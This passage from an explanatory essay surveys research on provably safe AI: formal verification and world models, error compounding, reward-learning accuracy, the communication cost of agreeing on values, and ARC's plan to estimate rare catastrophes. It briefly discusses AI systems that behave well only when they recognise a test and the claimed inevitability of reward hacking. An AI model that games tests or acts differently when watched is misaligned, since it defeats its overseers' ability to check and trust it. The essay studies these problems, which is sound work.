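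The main argument for proof is that testing can't provide the same assurance, especially if an AI can recognise a test and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and small errors add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps supports a confidence of at least

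(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

A model with an error rate of one in a thousand per step has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. For a 99% chance, its error rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

Guaranteed safe AI is still mostly a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it among approaches worth pursuing but notes that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to build.

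### Whether anyone can model the world closely enough

Andrew Dickson doubts that such guarantees will cover the threats that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he points out that engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

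Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. To prove that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, a developer might have to model every person who could read its answers. Even then, it is unclear what counts as misinformation, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Dickson adds that a buyer who receives a proof about a machine still has to check whether it applies to the machine they have.

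One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a claim nobody had made. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. The correction is fair, but a synthesiser that can't make any pathogen on a list may still make a dangerous virus that isn't on it.

Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson had also criticised, answered in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify and don't have to verify existing ones. He also wanted untrusted AI systems to supply proofs with their designs, so that trusted systems could check the proofs before anyone used the designs.

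Another commenter thought that this could protect a program from outside harm but couldn't stop it from harming other systems. For example, a program could send a series of harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every system the program might reach. Someone else asked whether Omohundro hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. Omohundro replied that he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. That is more achievable, because the owner of a database can specify what the database must never do, but an AI could still cause harm in other ways.

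Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if an AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a planner can choose actions whose results are easy to predict, while a guarantee has to cover every action the AI might take.

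People are especially hard to model, so one proposal is to describe a set of things each person might do and prove safety for every action in the set. But no moving car is safe if the set includes a pedestrian who jumps in front of it, so a proof that the car is safe would have to leave that case out.

In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which he thought would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The prediction about theorems was, if anything, cautious. But Dickson, who had already accepted that AI would probably help with proving, doubted that it would help as much with modelling and specification. The errors in AI-written specifications suggest he was at least partly right.

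### How wrong a definition can be

Even if nobody can write down exactly what people want, a nearly correct definition might be good enough. Joar Skalse, who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI proposal, asks in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* how close a learned goal must be to the true one before an AI can safely pursue it.

A useful measure of how close a learned goal is to H's true goal has to compare what the two goals would lead an AI to do. Comparing their scores isn't enough. Suppose H's true goal gives oranges a score of 1 and apples 0. A learned goal that gives oranges 1,000 and apples 0 looks very different, but it leads to the same purchases. If the true scores are instead 0.501 for oranges and 0.500 for apples, a learned goal with those scores swapped looks almost identical, but an AI pursuing it will always buy apples.

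A low average error isn't enough either. Suppose a learned goal scores 999 plans correctly but gives the highest score to one disastrous plan. Its average error is small, but an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan will pick the disastrous one.

Skalse is particularly interested in inverse reinforcement learning, the method that led an AI to conclude that H loves traffic. The method's assumptions about how behaviour relates to wants will never be exactly right. It may still work if small errors in those assumptions cause only small errors in the inferred goal, but if they can cause large ones, Skalse thinks researchers should probably give up on it. The agenda covers only how to get the definition right, and making an AI adopt it is a separate problem.

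### How much people would have to agree on

People also have to agree on what to specify. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies a group of *N* people and AI systems that discuss *M* objectives. They start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates for each objective differ by at most *ε*, with high probability. In the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange is at least proportional to

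*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*).

Twice as many objectives therefore need at least twice as much communication, and ten times as many participants need a hundred times as much. This holds even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

Nayebi concludes that trying to encode "all human values" is intractable and that developers should look for a small set of values that people can agree on. The formula supports this conclusion if the number of values is astronomically large. It is less discouraging for a few hundred values, since the work required grows only in proportion to *M*. The formula also describes the worst case, and people may start much closer to agreement.

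Another of Nayebi's results concerns rare dangers. If something goes wrong in one case in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Nayebi argues that reward hacking is therefore inevitable in large enough settings, and that testers should focus on situations where mistakes would be most serious. The mathematics shows that some bad cases will escape notice, but whether an AI will exploit them depends on what its behaviour is aimed at.

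### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, plans to deal with rare dangers by using a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for examples. ARC would then train the model to lower that estimate. These estimates would be well-founded, but they would not be proofs.

An ARC researcher illustrates the difference from ordinary testing by asking what fraction of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone tests 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 530 do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 53%. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a reason to expect about half and treats the untested numbers as unrelated to the tested ones, so its estimate stays close to 50%. The rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour,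 which matters for an AI that may behave well only when someone is testing it.

So far, ARC has a method that beats sampling for simple neural networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms during training. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. Although the plan relies on looking inside models, it also needs a mathematical function that defines how good a model's outputs are. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the work.

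### Which kinds of help can be specified

The date-counting program is easy to specify once someone supplies a list of the firm's holidays. Many other requests can be only partly specified.

| Request | What a specification could require | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of numbers | The same numbers, in order | How long it takes |
| Compress a file | Decompressing it restores the original | Whether the file gets any smaller |
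| Count the firm's working days | Weekdays that are not on the holiday list | Whether the list is right |
| Drive to the station | A safe distance from other cars, given a model of traffic | Whether people drive as the model assumes |
| Buy fruit that H will enjoy | H's approval before any purchase | Whether H enjoys it |

Proofs are most useful when a request is about symbols, such as numbers or code, and someone can state exactly what counts as success. They can also enforce limits on a task that nobody can fully specify. An assistant that manages H's shopping could come with a proof that its software never spends more than £20 without H's approval. This would limit the damage from both bad motives and bad judgement, but it wouldn't make the assistant good at choosing what to buy. Kosoy's regret bounds do cover how well the assistant serves H, but they depend on assumptions about H that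 no proof can confirm.

Advice is among the hardest kinds of help to specify, because whether it does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what harm is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that instead of requiring a chatbot never to give harmful advice, a developer could require it never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful. Verifying this would take a much less detailed model of the world, but the developer would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.
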